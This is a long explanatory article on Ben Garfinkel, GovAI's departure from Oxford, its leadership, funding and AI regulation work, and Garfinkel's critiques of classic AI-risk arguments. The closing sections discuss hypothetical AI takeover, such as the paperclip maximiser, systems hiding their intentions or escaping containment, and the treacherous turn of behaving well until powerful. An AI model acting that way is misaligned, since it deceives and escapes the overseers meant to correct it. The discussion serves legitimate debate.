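# Ben Garfinkel and the leadership of GovAI after it left Oxford

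## How GovAI began and why it left Oxford

Ben Garfinkel is the executive director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank with offices in London and Washington, DC. Its researchers study how governments and companies should handle advanced artificial intelligence, including which risks are backed by good evidence, which rules might help, and how AI will affect jobs and growth. They publish much of this work and do some of it privately for officials and firms. GovAI also trains newcomers, and by its own count its full-time fellowships now take more than a hundred people a year. Garfinkel studied physics, mathematics and philosophy at Yale, then went to Oxford for a doctorate in international relations. His thesis was about the role of economic growth in promoting international security, according to GovAI's page *Ben Garfinkel*. Before he ran GovAI, he drew notice for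 a 2018 talk that questioned published arguments for the risk of an AI catastrophe.

AI governance is the study and design of the laws, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. GovAI was one of the first groups to work on it. From 2018 to 2021 it was part of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research institute on long-term risks. A central subject at FHI was existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent and severe damage to humanity's prospects. Much of GovAI's early money came from funders close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find, by evidence and argument, where effort and money do the most good. Longtermism, a view common among the movement's members, holds that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now.

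### From Yale to Oxford

GovAI grew out of the Global Politics of AI Research Group, which started at Yale University in 2016. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, was the founding director, and Garfinkel was a founding member. A successor at Oxford, the Governance of AI Program, followed in 2017. In 2018 it became the Centre for the Governance of AI, a part of FHI, which Dafoe also led. GovAI's *Team* also credits Jade Leung, now an AI adviser to the British prime minister, with helping to found and lead it. By October 2021, GovAI wrote, Garfinkel had been involved for five years and was a research fellow at FHI and the head of its AI governance team.

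GovAI has given two founding years, 2018 and 2016. *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, GovAI's June 2021 announcement that it was leaving Oxford, gives 2018 in the main text and lists the two earlier groups as predecessors in a footnote. GovAI's website now gives 2016, and Garfinkel began its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) by saying that it was founded ten years earlier. Nobody disputes that the centre has existed under its present name since 2018 and that the group that became the centre has existed since 2016. GovAI may now prefer the earlier date because it is the more natural one for an organisation that no longer belongs to Oxford.

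### The departure in 2021

GovAI left Oxford after DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, offered Dafoe a senior role. Dafoe hoped to keep his Oxford position as well, but the university told GovAI that he could not hold both, and that GovAI would lose its status as an Oxford research centre if he went to DeepMind. GovAI's leaders responded by turning it into a nonprofit.

The other reasons GovAI gave suggest that the university's answer hastened a move the centre's leaders already found attractive. They had earlier considered setting up a nonprofit to support what they called the "longtermist AI governance community". (GovAI's current description of its mission does not use the word "longtermist".) They expected much less administration outside the university and more room for new activities. Most of the centre's members also already worked at other universities, companies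 and think tanks. In January 2022, in GovAI's annual report for 2021, Garfinkel singled out the new flexibility in hiring, fundraising, operations and programmes as a particularly significant result of leaving. This is GovAI's own account, and the university may have seen the matter differently.

The June announcement's author promises, in the first person, to help set up the new organisation and refers by name to Dafoe, Garfinkel and four colleagues, so none of those six wrote it. Markus Anderljung, later GovAI's director of policy and research, is a plausible candidate, though this is a guess. He is not among the six, and Garfinkel later named him first among the people who had carried out the move.

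GovAI's leadership plans changed between June and the relaunch. In June, GovAI expected Dafoe to continue as a co-leader and had not yet named anyone to lead beside him. It listed Garfinkel only as one of five FHI colleagues likely to be "prominently involved", pending the university's approval. When GovAI relaunched on 29 October 2021, Garfinkel was in charge as Acting Director. Dafoe had become President, advising the organisation and collaborating on research while heading DeepMind's team for long-term AI strategy and governance. GovAI did not explain the change when it announced the relaunch.

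The first team under Garfinkel was small. Anderljung was head of policy, Alexis Carlier head of strategy and Anne le Roux operations manager. Joslyn Barnhart led applied research, Anton Korinek led the work on the economics of AI, and Noemi Dreksler ran surveys. Robert Trager led the strategic modelling team, which included Eoghan Stafford, and Toby Shevlane was about to join as a research fellow. GovAI was also looking for a chief of staff to take over various duties, most of which Garfinkel was handling at the time. The five members of the advisory board were Dafoe, the philosopher Toby Ord, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

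Garfinkel reported that GovAI had raised $3.8 million for its work in the coming years. GovAI thanked the Long-Term Future Fund, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, Jaan Tallinn (who gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund), an anonymous donor, and Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with roots in effective altruism that is now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy was by far the most important of these sources. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI* records a single grant of $2,537,600 over two years, for research and for training people who wanted to enter the field. When a reader asked about the anonymous donor, GovAI answered that it was a not-for-profit organisation funded from outside the AI industry.

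### The conflict-of-interest objection

A commenter on the June announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, objected to the plan to have Dafoe as co-leader. The commenter pointed out that Alphabet owns DeepMind and that many possible rules for AI companies could affect Alphabet's share price. GovAI's research agenda included the question of when the state should step in and what legal tools it has to control AI companies. The commenter asked how an organisation co-led by a DeepMind employee would handle this subject, and was also worried about anything GovAI "does (or avoids doing)" about regulation.

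In January 2022 the same commenter withdrew the premise that Alphabet has an obligation to maximise its share price, but maintained that the main point still held. It does, because the objection depends only on the weaker assumption that a senior employee has financial or personal reasons not to damage the employer.

GovAI accepted that such conflicts needed managing and said that its research on regulation would continue. Its policy work so far, it argued, had been cautious and had seldom taken a position on whether there should be more regulation or less. It had not settled its rules yet but expected to adopt several:

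- Neither industry, policy nor academia would have a majority on the board.
- Anyone with a clear conflict would step out of the decision concerned, for example if GovAI were to rank AI companies by how responsible they were.

It added that most of the people who collaborated with GovAI would have other employers and would not be under its close management.

Recusal is a sensible answer for specific decisions, such as a hire or a ranking. It does less about the choice of research topics over several years, which was half of the commenter's worry, because nobody may notice a project that never started. The assurance about cautious policy work does not help much here either, because one would also expect GovAI to be reluctant to judge companies or call for regulation if the conflict mattered. None of this shows that DeepMind influenced GovAI's research, and the commenter did not allege that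 it had. The October arrangement, whatever the reason for it, met part of the objection by giving final authority to someone who did not work for DeepMind.

After the relaunch, GovAI published a policy on conflicts and funding. In the 2021 version, which the commenter quoted, GovAI said it did "not currently accept funding from private companies" and promised to refuse any donation it believed might compromise the independence or accuracy of its work. The commenter welcomed this but wanted GovAI to rule out company money in future too, arguing that the mere prospect of it can influence an organisation. The commenter also suggested that every board member should have to approve money from outside effective altruism, since judging which gifts are compromising is subjective and it is tempting to say yes.

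GovAI did not go that far. The version on its website in May 2026, *Conflict of interest*, refers to "for-profit organisations" instead of private companies, so the rule clearly covers a listed company such as Alphabet. The word "currently" is still there. The rule concerns donations, and GovAI does not say in the policy whether firms may pay for the private analysis it does for them. The text is stricter on recusal than the 2021 reply. Staff and affiliates with a moderate or strong conflict must stay out of the decision, and those with a strong one must also not share their opinions.

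Dafoe chaired GovAI's advisory board for a time, left the board in 2024, and is now one of GovAI's affiliates, a looser group of outside collaborators. GovAI lists him and three other affiliates (Barnhart, William Isaac and Andrew Trask) as employees of DeepMind, now Google DeepMind.

### Independence in two stages

GovAI called itself a nonprofit from October 2021, but for almost three years it had no legal entity of its own. The Centre for Effective Altruism, an established charity, acted as its fiscal sponsor, which meant that it held GovAI's money and took legal responsibility for it. Open Philanthropy's $2.5 million grant to GovAI, for instance, went through the Centre.

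In later documents, GovAI names the sponsor as Effective Ventures, the umbrella organisation to which the Centre for Effective Altruism belonged. GovAI described the arrangement as temporary and ran its own affairs. Garfinkel made the final decision on most matters, but the trustees of Effective Ventures held ultimate authority. GovAI committed to following its advisory board's recommendations, though they were not binding.

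*Bad Omens in current EA Governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized this structure, citing a $177,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to GovAI in July 2021. Effective Ventures ran the fund and also sponsored GovAI, so it had in effect funded one of its own projects, which the author considered misleading to donors. In a later edit, the author acknowledged that the structure was probably meant to share administration and oversight, but doubted that it was the right choice. The complaint was mainly about Effective Ventures, and the sum was small beside the $3.8 million, but the grant shows that GovAI was still far from independent.

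The second stage came in 2024, when Effective Ventures was breaking up into separate organisations. In January, Nathan (2024) announced in *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures* that the Centre for Effective Altruism was leaving too. GovAI reported in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) that it had completed its own separation that year. Its exit can be dated to around 7 August 2024, when its UK company was incorporated, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for CENTRE FOR THE GOVERNANCE OF AI (15883729)*. The UK company is a subsidiary of a new American 501(c)(3), a tax-exempt charity, which Charity Navigator's *CENTRE FOR THE GOVERNANCE OF AI INC* lists at a New York address.

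This explains why GovAI calls 2025 its "first full year as an independent organization", four years after it left the university. The EA Forum wiki entry *Centre for the Governance of AI* dates GovAI's independence to June 2021, but GovAI had only announced the plan by then and was still forming a board and raising money. GovAI's conflict-of-interest page still described the sponsorship as current in May 2026, well over a year after it had ended.

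When GovAI became legally independent, its advisory board became a formal board of directors. Dafoe and Cotra left at that point. Ord, Toner and McCauley stayed, and two academics joined them: Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI at Cambridge.

### What remained in Oxford

FHI closed in April 2024, a few months before GovAI's UK company was formed. GovAI had left the university more than two years earlier and did not close with FHI. Although the relaunched organisation was separate from the university, it worked in the same Oxford building as FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, and it kept its office in the city until it moved to London in April 2025.

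Some personal ties to the university outlasted both the institute and the office. Several are with the Oxford Martin School, a part of the university that houses an AI Governance Initiative. Ord is a senior researcher at the Initiative and was still on GovAI's board when the annual report for 2025 appeared, though GovAI no longer lists him among its directors. Andrew Sutton, a GovAI affiliate, is a visiting fellow at the Initiative. The Oxford Martin School's page *Ben Garfinkel* lists him as a postdoctoral researcher there, but it may be out of date, since it still calls him GovAI's Director, a title that GovAI has changed to Executive Director.

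## GovAI's leaders, policy work and offices since 2021

### Who runs GovAI

Garfinkel was Acting Director from the relaunch until at least May 2023. He had become Director by May 2024, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* (2024), and Executive Director by March 2026. Under all three titles he has set GovAI's direction and made the key decisions. In early 2024 he also oversaw the research. Markus Anderljung seems to have taken over this role later that year, when GovAI widened his post from Head of Policy to Director of Policy and Research.

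In March 2026 the senior leadership team was Garfinkel and four others. Anderljung led the research and advisory work, Georg Arndt was chief of staff and managed the non-research staff, Valerie Belu ran the talent programmes, and Abraham Rowe ran operations. Arndt and Belu still hold their posts, but by late November 2026 GovAI listed John Halstead as Director of Research, Anderljung as Principal Researcher and Katherine Gilmore as Head of Operations, and no longer listed Rowe.

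Halstead has a doctorate in political philosophy. In 2024 he was a Research Scholar, a one-year visiting post, and by early 2026 he was leading GovAI's work on modelling threats from AI. Nobody at GovAI now has the title of director or head of policy, though the titles may have changed more than the priorities.

Since Toby Ord's departure in 2026, the board's four members have been Jeffrey Ding, Tasha McCauley, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Helen Toner. In 2021, GovAI had in mind a rule that no one sector should have a majority. The current board would meet that rule unless Toner is counted as an academic, which would give academics three of the four seats. She could be counted either way, because she is the interim head of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which does policy research but belongs to Georgetown University.

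### Anderljung and the move into policy

After GovAI left Oxford, Garfinkel wanted it to do more policy development and to help connect research with policy. Anderljung has been the most visible person in this work. In 2022 he was seconded to the British Cabinet Office, where he advised on how the UK should regulate AI, according to GovAI's page *Markus Anderljung*. In 2024 he took on another outside role as a vice-chair for drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, places duties on the developers of the most capable models, and the code explains how a company can meet them. He was one of many drafters, so the code is weak evidence of what GovAI itself would have chosen.

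Governments became much more interested in AI in 2023, when Britain hosted the first global AI Safety Summit. GovAI wrote memos for British officials and lent staff to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Garfinkel, who had been reluctant to recommend policies in 2018, co-wrote a post on what the summit should try to accomplish. He and Anderljung also met policymakers in Washington.

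By then GovAI could less easily say, as it had in 2021, that its policy work seldom took sides on regulation, because several of its researchers had put their names to a detailed argument for more regulation.

### The case for regulating frontier AI

Anderljung was the first of the 24 authors of *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). Garfinkel was not among them. By "frontier AI" they meant highly capable general-purpose models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They saw three difficulties in regulating such models, which GovAI summarised in its report for that year:

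- Dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, so a developer may not know what it has built.
- Once a model is in use, nobody can reliably prevent people from misusing it.
- It is hard to stop the capabilities from spreading to others.

"Frontier AI Regulation" concluded that industry self-regulation was a good first step but that governments would have to intervene. It called for official safety standards, a duty on developers to register and report so that regulators could anticipate developments, and a means of enforcement. This could be a supervisory authority with powers to punish violations, or a licence that a company would need for its frontier models. As a first set of standards, the paper proposed that developers assess the risks before releasing a model, let outsiders examine it, base the release decision on the results and monitor the model afterwards. Anderljung discussed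 many of the same tools, together with legal liability, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation.

Licensing was the contentious part. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, replied in July 2023 that licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably be ineffective or backfire by concentrating power. A large company can afford a licence more easily than a newcomer can, and it usually has more say over the licensing standards. The concern was greater because people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had helped write the paper, and all three companies were likely to be among the first to qualify.

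The rules were meant only for the most capable models, which few small firms could afford to train in 2023. But better chips and methods make any given capability cheaper, so a fixed threshold catches more developers every year. Anderljung and four co-authors took up a related problem in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). According to GovAI's summary, controlling which systems people build and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and it hampers good uses along with bad ones. Anderljung and his co-authors proposed that society should also learn to avoid, withstand and repair the harm from misuse.

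Legislators have since adopted much of the 2023 programme. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, and the European Commission can fine them if they do not. California and New York passed laws in 2025 requiring the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. None of the three laws includes the programme's licence, which a company would have to obtain before releasing a model.

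It is hard to tell how much the paper contributed to this. Expert witnesses cited it in testimony to both houses of the US Congress. The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a study for governments by experts from many countries, also cited it, so people who advise lawmakers have read it. Anderljung's work on the code is a more direct link in the EU, but the code could only spell out duties that legislators had already agreed.

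GovAI's later proposals focus on how detailed AI rules should be. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which Garfinkel and Anderljung wrote with others, compares broad principles, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", with specific rules, such as a prescribed test for dangerous capabilities. It advises regulators to choose a level of detail between the two for each requirement and expect to change it later. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, describes British policy as less cautious than the EU's but more willing to address risks than that of the US. It proposes a flexible, principles-based UK regulator for advanced AI.

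### Checking whether companies follow their own policies

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, several frontier AI companies promised to write safety frameworks. These are policies that set out which model capabilities are too dangerous without added protections and what the company will do about them. GovAI has given some of the companies feedback on their frameworks, and in November 2024 it held a conference on the subject with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

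Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company does what its safety framework requires. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Aidan Homewood, Garfinkel and others, explores having an independent party from outside the company check this. The paper discusses who could do the review, what information the reviewer could see, how to assess compliance, when to do the review, how much to publish, and how the findings should affect the development and release of models. For each of these choices, it offers a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive version, so a company could start small.

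The authors expect reviews to improve compliance and to reassure people inside and outside the company. They also warn that a reviewer with access to sensitive information is a security risk, that reviews cost money, and that a bad result can damage the company's reputation. They think good practice from other industries could reduce these problems but not remove them. Because the scheme is voluntary, companies that fear a bad result can decline a review, though that fear is also one of the main reasons a company would take one seriously.

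A bigger limitation is that the reviewer checks only whether the company keeps its own promises, so a company with a vague or undemanding framework could pass easily. Some companies' frameworks, for instance, allow them to lower their protections if a competitor releases a comparable model. GovAI's researchers have criticised this practice, but a company that followed it would still be complying with its framework. In 2024, GovAI's researchers designed a rubric for grading the frameworks themselves. GovAI would be an awkward choice of reviewer because it advises companies on the same documents.

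Under the new laws, a company's safety policy is no longer purely voluntary. For 2026, GovAI planned to study how companies can comply with the requirements in California, New York and the EU, including how to audit compliance. Anderljung has also co-written a proposal for broader audits, in which outsiders would verify companies' claims about safety and security.

Using these frameworks also requires an estimate of how much risk a given capability brings. Luca Righetti, who started GovAI's threat modelling team, tried to estimate this for bioterrorism in a December 2025 report. He supposed that AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which he equated with 12,000 additional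 expected deaths a year. Dividing the deaths by the added probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the result depends heavily on how deadly such an epidemic is expected to be. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the report and arrived at similar central estimates, but all were very uncertain.

### London and Washington

In April 2025 GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in central London. It had expected to outgrow its old office, and it wanted room for larger groups of fellows, visiting experts and events. It said it chose London to have more people to hire from, to be nearer to policymakers and to have closer contact with other civil society organisations. One such event, in November 2025, covered the two years since the first AI Safety Summit. The speakers included Britain's AI minister, a research scientist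 from Google DeepMind and a member of Anthropic's international policy staff.

GovAI took longer to establish itself in Washington. In its report for 2023, GovAI said it hoped to hire one or two policy researchers there and to set up a permanent team if that went well. A year later, it reported spending less time on policymakers in the US than on those in the UK and the EU. The first Washington fellowship began in October 2025 with 13 fellows, and 17 more joined in the summer of 2026. GovAI also started a part-time course for people who work in Congress, the executive branch and think tanks.

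On 13 November 2026 GovAI (2026) announced that it had opened a permanent office in the city. It wants to expand its US policy research team from five people to "dozens" in the coming years, because it expects those years to be critical for American AI policy. It did not say when the team would reach that size or who would pay for the expansion.

GovAI's American research differs from its European work. In the past year its researchers have written about AI's effect on American jobs, the economics of data centres, barriers to using AI in the US military, and AI-enabled cyberattacks on the power grid. In 2025 they also worked on export promotion and on how the Department of Labor could measure AI's effects on work, a task set by the US government's AI Action Plan. Little of this research is about binding rules for AI developers. GovAI seems to have chosen questions that the current administration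 is already asking. This is a sensible way for a newcomer to be heard, but it risks letting the administration decide what GovAI studies.

In one of these studies, Amelia Michael compared the cost of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in the US and in the United Arab Emirates, where American companies are increasingly interested in building. She found that the total costs were similar, which suggests that the companies have motives other than lower costs, such as obtaining subsidies or protecting themselves against delays at home. Public data are sparse, and she treated the figures as provisional.

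### Money, staff and fellows

GovAI has grown fast on every measure it publishes. The figures below come from its annual reports.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $3.9 million | $6.07 million | $11.9 million |
| Full-time staff at year's end | about 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Fellowship applications | 670 | 9,700 | 18,000 |
| Seasonal fellows | 24 | 36 | 81 |

The staff figures include people in visiting positions. The research team grew from 11 to 17 in 2025. Spending rose much faster than staff that year, partly because of the new London office. Facilities and equipment rose from about 10% of the budget in 2024 to about 20% in 2025, which works out at roughly $1.8 million more, or 30% of the total increase in spending. Some of that was the one-off cost of fitting out the office.

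Seasonal fellows spend three months at GovAI on a supervised research project. Garfinkel wrote in his introduction to the report for 2025 that there were 74 that year, but the chapter on talent programmes gives 81. The higher number is almost certainly right, because GovAI described the total as a 125% increase on the 36 fellows of 2024, which gives exactly 81. GovAI also called its target of about 100 for 2026 an increase of nearly 25%, which fits 81 but not 74.

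The programme has kept growing. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents 36 fellows from one London cohort, as many as GovAI hosted in all of 2024. GovAI is also moving beyond research training. Its *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026), a job advertisement from July, offers founders of new AI governance organisations a year's salary and about $150,000 in seed money from partner funders.

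In 2025 GovAI's main funders were Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker that advises large donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, was the largest funder up to 2024, when GovAI expected a new grant from it to cover most of GovAI's costs for two years. GovAI knows that this dependence is a weakness. It planned to hire a full-time fundraiser in 2024, then planned to do so in 2025, but in late November 2026 nobody on its staff list had a fundraising title. Expanding in Washington on the scale GovAI has in mind will make the problem more urgent, unless its current funders are willing to pay for the expansion.

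### Alumni in government

Jade Leung, GovAI's co-founder, is its most prominent former member in government. She worked at OpenAI and co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*. She then became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, which she helped establish, and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She left both full-time posts at the end of September 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she remains in government as the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce. In late November, GovAI still listed her in her old posts.

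Her career shows that someone who helped build GovAI gained the British government's trust and had real influence on its AI policy. It does not show that GovAI's research changed that policy, or that she took GovAI's side on any particular question. It is also poor evidence of the fellowships' value, since she was one of GovAI's leaders, not a trainee.

GovAI reports that about 60% of its former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. Recent fellows have gone to the AI Security Institute, and others to the EU's AI Office and the US Department of Commerce. Many have joined companies that GovAI studies, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so the network that gives GovAI access to governments also ties it more closely to the industry.

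In a 2024 survey, former fellows estimated that the programme had, on average, advanced their careers by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. People are not good judges of what they would have done otherwise, and those who enjoyed the programme may have been more likely to respond. Selection is a bigger problem, because GovAI accepted fewer than one in 200 applicants in 2025, and people who get through such a selective process would often have found good jobs without the programme. GovAI could learn more by comparing its fellows' careers with those of applicants it narrowly rejected. It has already built a database of its alumni's careers, which would provide the data on fellows.

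## Garfinkel's objections to the classic AI-risk arguments, 2018–2020

In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel mainly criticised the argument that an advanced AI system could destroy civilisation by accident. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, had made this argument in a series of essays. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Garfinkel's institute, FHI, had made it at length in his best-known work, the 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

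### The classic argument

The details vary between authors, but Garfinkel, in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, found a common story in their work:

1. Over a short period, a single AI system becomes far more capable than any other system and any human. Such a jump is a discontinuity.
2. Its makers give it a goal, which turns out to be quite simple.
3. The system pursues that goal against its makers' intent, and they cannot stop it.

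The usual illustration is a paperclip factory whose owner receives a superintelligent AI with a slot for a goal and writes "maximize paperclip production". The AI works out that the best way to do this is to take over the world's resources and turn them all into paperclips. The owner also wanted the world to continue existing but didn't include that in the goal. Proponents add that human preferences are too intricate for anyone to write down in full.

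### Importance and leverage

Garfinkel gave the talk at EA Global, the effective altruism movement's conference, in London in 2018, and the transcript appeared in 2019. At the time, only about 5% of Open Philanthropy's grants went to risks from AI, but people were already changing careers to work on them. He thought it was a good time to check whether the original reasons still held.

Garfinkel started with an argument simpler than the paperclip story. It holds that the far future matters most, that technology will change it greatly, and that AI will probably change it more than most technologies, so working on AI is a good way to influence the future. He largely accepted the premises but denied that the conclusion followed. He argued that longtermists should focus on leverage, meaning whether action now can change the long-run future in a lasting and foreseeable way. For example, an Englishman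 in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well lived at an extremely important time, but it is hard to say what he could have done that would foreseeably improve the world today.

One commenter on Garfinkel's talk replied that AI differs from steam power because there is a serious chance that an AI accident "will kill us all". Safety research and good policy could lower that chance, and nobody in 1780 had a comparable danger to avert. If the commenter is right about the danger, the comparison with 1780 fails, because extinction is permanent. But the accident argument was supposed to establish that there is a serious chance of extinction, so a reply that assumes this cannot support the argument.

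Another commenter pointed out that a wheel has to be round, whereas many kinds of AI might become powerful, and early choices could persist because switching would be difficult. This makes influence more plausible, but it does not show that anyone could foresee which choices would be good.

In a 2020 EA Forum discussion, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel explained that early farming societies could not steer the agricultural revolution because groups that refused to farm lost ground to groups that did. Farming spread even though some evidence suggests that people often preferred hunting and gathering. AI might be different if one political community got far ahead of the rest, or if machines eventually kept values and institutions stable. He agreed with a reader that the faster AI progresses, the weaker the comparison with earlier revolutions becomes. The leverage objection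 therefore applies if progress is gradual, but it cannot be used against someone who expects a sudden jump.

### Instability and lock-in

The talk went on to three more specific reasons for working on AI: instability, lock-in and accidents.

The worry about instability is that AI could make a war between great powers more likely by shifting power between countries, favouring attackers over defenders, or making it easier to misjudge an opponent. Garfinkel found this plausible and badly neglected, but so little research existed that nobody could say whether AI would be destabilising. He also doubted that a war of middling size by historical standards would still matter in the far future, a view he admitted was "somewhat callous".

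Lock-in means that a decision about AI becomes permanent, for better or worse. People who worry about it cite the US Constitution and the outcome of the Second World War, which have shaped events long afterwards. Garfinkel replied that few human choices, apart from the major religions, have lasted many centuries, and that it is very hard to know what to make permanent for a world that will be quite different. He did not expect irreversible decisions about AI soon. In the questions afterwards, he granted that people might eventually hand control to machines and be unable to take it back, but he thought people today could do little about it if that took a thousand years.

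His 2020 writing makes the historical part of this objection look weaker. If an AI-based world could keep values stable in a way no earlier society could, the short life of past institutions is a poor guide to how long that world's values would last.

### The case from accidents

Garfinkel spent the most time on accidents. He complained that the literature on them consisted mostly of one book and one man's essays, and that most of it was older than the recent rise of deep learning, the method behind modern AI. He said it relied on thought experiments and on vague concepts such as "optimization power", and that many AI researchers who came across a summary of it were unconvinced. He told the audience to be cautious about his own criticisms, since he was not a technical researcher.

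His more specific objections were to individual steps in the argument. He said nobody had shown that a sudden jump by one system was likely, and referred the audience to the researchers Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, who had written about this in more detail.

Garfinkel also thought the paperclip example had the order of events backwards. Its system is already highly intelligent when it receives its goal, whereas machine learning developers usually begin with a goal or some form of feedback, and the system's behaviour takes shape as its ability grows.

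Finally, he questioned whether the complexity of human preferences was such an obstacle. Machines had learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters from examples and feedback, even though nobody can write down exact rules for doing either.

A commenter objected that the classic texts never put capability before goals. In those texts, the commenter argued, the jump in capability comes from an AI that improves itself, and such an AI already has some goal. The commenter read the paperclip machine, with its slot for inserting a goal, as an illustration of other points and not a prediction of how anyone will build AI, and also asked why the order should matter, since an accident could happen either way.

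The commenter is probably right about the texts, but the order does matter, for a good reason the same commenter later gave. If the system has its goal before it becomes powerful, people have a period in which to test and contain it, because it cannot yet escape or hide its intentions. Garfinkel's point depends only on that period existing, whatever Bostrom and Yudkowsky meant.

Garfinkel's point about faces and helicopters holds up less well. As the commenter put it, the danger comes from a system that has any values other than human ones, even if it understands exactly what people want. Garfinkel's examples weaken the paperclip story by showing that a system can learn preferences nobody has written down, but they don't show that training will make the system care about those preferences.

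Other critics replied that the danger does not require a single jump. A reader on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people write about AI risk, suggested that an AI could improve gradually in isolation and escape only when it was already superintelligent. The change would still be sudden for the rest of the world, because the developer would have to get far ahead of everyone else. Garfinkel's doubts about discontinuity therefore apply to most of this scenario too. In a better version of the reply, many dangerous systems arrive gradually, and Garfinkel addressed that version in 2020.

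### Justification drift and the shortage of critics

Garfinkel warned the audience about what he called justification drift. If a community stays just as interested in AI while its reasons keep changing, it may be looking for reasons to support a conclusion it has already reached. He compared such drift to a car's check-engine light, which is a reason to look for a problem but does not identify it.

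When asked whether he had seen people's reasons for worrying about AI change, Garfinkel said that his own had. Accidents first drew him to the subject, but by 2018 he gave relatively more weight to instability. He had also met technical researchers who once worried about an explosive jump in AI capabilities and now defended their concern about accidents without assuming one.

The LessWrong reader thought the warning was apt and gave a further example. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, relied more and more on newer arguments about how machine learning goes wrong, which the reader considered good but far from conclusive.

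This reader's main lesson from the talk was that the field had no good critics. Prominent sceptics in machine learning thought the arguments so obviously wrong that they did not bother to answer them in detail. The reader offered the flattering explanation that there are many separate routes to an AI catastrophe, so anyone who studies them carefully will probably find one convincing. That may be true, but it makes the position hard to refute, because its supporters can give up any one route and keep the conclusion. Garfinkel's warning is most useful in this situation.

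Other LessWrong users wanted critics to stay and defend their criticisms against replies. A writer of sceptical pieces answered that getting any replies was frustratingly hard. One user asked when a lack of good criticism becomes evidence that a claim is true, and another said that it depends on how many people have had reason to examine the claim. By Garfinkel's account very few had, so the lack of good criticism was weak evidence for either side.

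In the 2020 discussion, a reader objected to any suggestion that nobody had noticed the flaws before. Garfinkel agreed that people had, and named Grace and the economist Robin Hanson, who had written good critiques more than a decade earlier. This made it more puzzling to him that so many people in the movement had been so sure. He felt that "something went wrong, epistemically", but did not know what.

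Another participant instead recalled that the main positions were already in place by 2016 or 2017, that few people had changed their minds in any major way, and that newcomers had changed the mix of views. To the extent that this is right, the change of arguments is less suspicious, because different people were giving different reasons.

### Why Garfinkel still favoured work on AI

Despite these objections, Garfinkel did not advise people against the field. He told the audience in 2018 that AI safety and governance stood "head and shoulders" above most other areas, because they offered plausible ways to help and fewer than about a hundred people worked on them with the very long term in mind. He said that no cause had a decisive argument behind it. He thought nuclear war and pandemics had a clearer minimum level of risk, but that AI was still possibly the most promising area.

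He also rejected the common argument that advanced AI is too far away to worry about. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Garfinkel answered that nobody could be that confident about timing, and that it was hard to put the chance of major developments within 30 years below 1%.

Garfinkel was much less willing to say what governments should do. When asked for policies, he said he was "quite hesitant" to recommend anything substantial and suggested only more expertise and better dialogue between the public and private sectors. By 2020 he was more positive about careers in government. He expected governments to matter in most scenarios where AI governance proved useful, partly because companies cannot create binding safety rules or international agreements on their own, though he did not say what those rules should be.

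### The brain in a box

In July 2020, 80,000 Hours released an interview of over two and a half hours in which Howie Lempel questioned Garfinkel about the same arguments. Recording had begun nine months earlier. Garfinkel went further than he had in the talk, saying he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling.

Garfinkel used the phrase "brain in a box" for the picture he thought lay behind the classic argument, in which a single system with very broad intelligence suddenly appears in a world with little advanced AI. He thought it more likely that developers would train many systems of intermediate skill and generality over a period of years and use them in different areas, making smaller mistakes first and learning from them.

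In the online discussion, he illustrated this with a house-cleaning robot whose only goal is to minimise dust. Its developers would notice that the goal was bad long before the robot could take over the world, and probably before it could use a door handle. Most simple goals would fail about as obviously, so companies would need better methods of teaching machines what people want before they could make a useful product. For a catastrophe to happen, those better methods would have to produce murderous systems, and the problem would have to go unnoticed until it was too late. Garfinkel doubted both conditions. If a method tended to make systems deceptive, he expected people to catch some failed attempts early on.

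In reply, readers raised what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. A system with bad goals might behave well while people could switch it off, and act on those goals only once it was powerful enough. One reader added that training can never reproduce a situation in which the system really is the most powerful agent on Earth.

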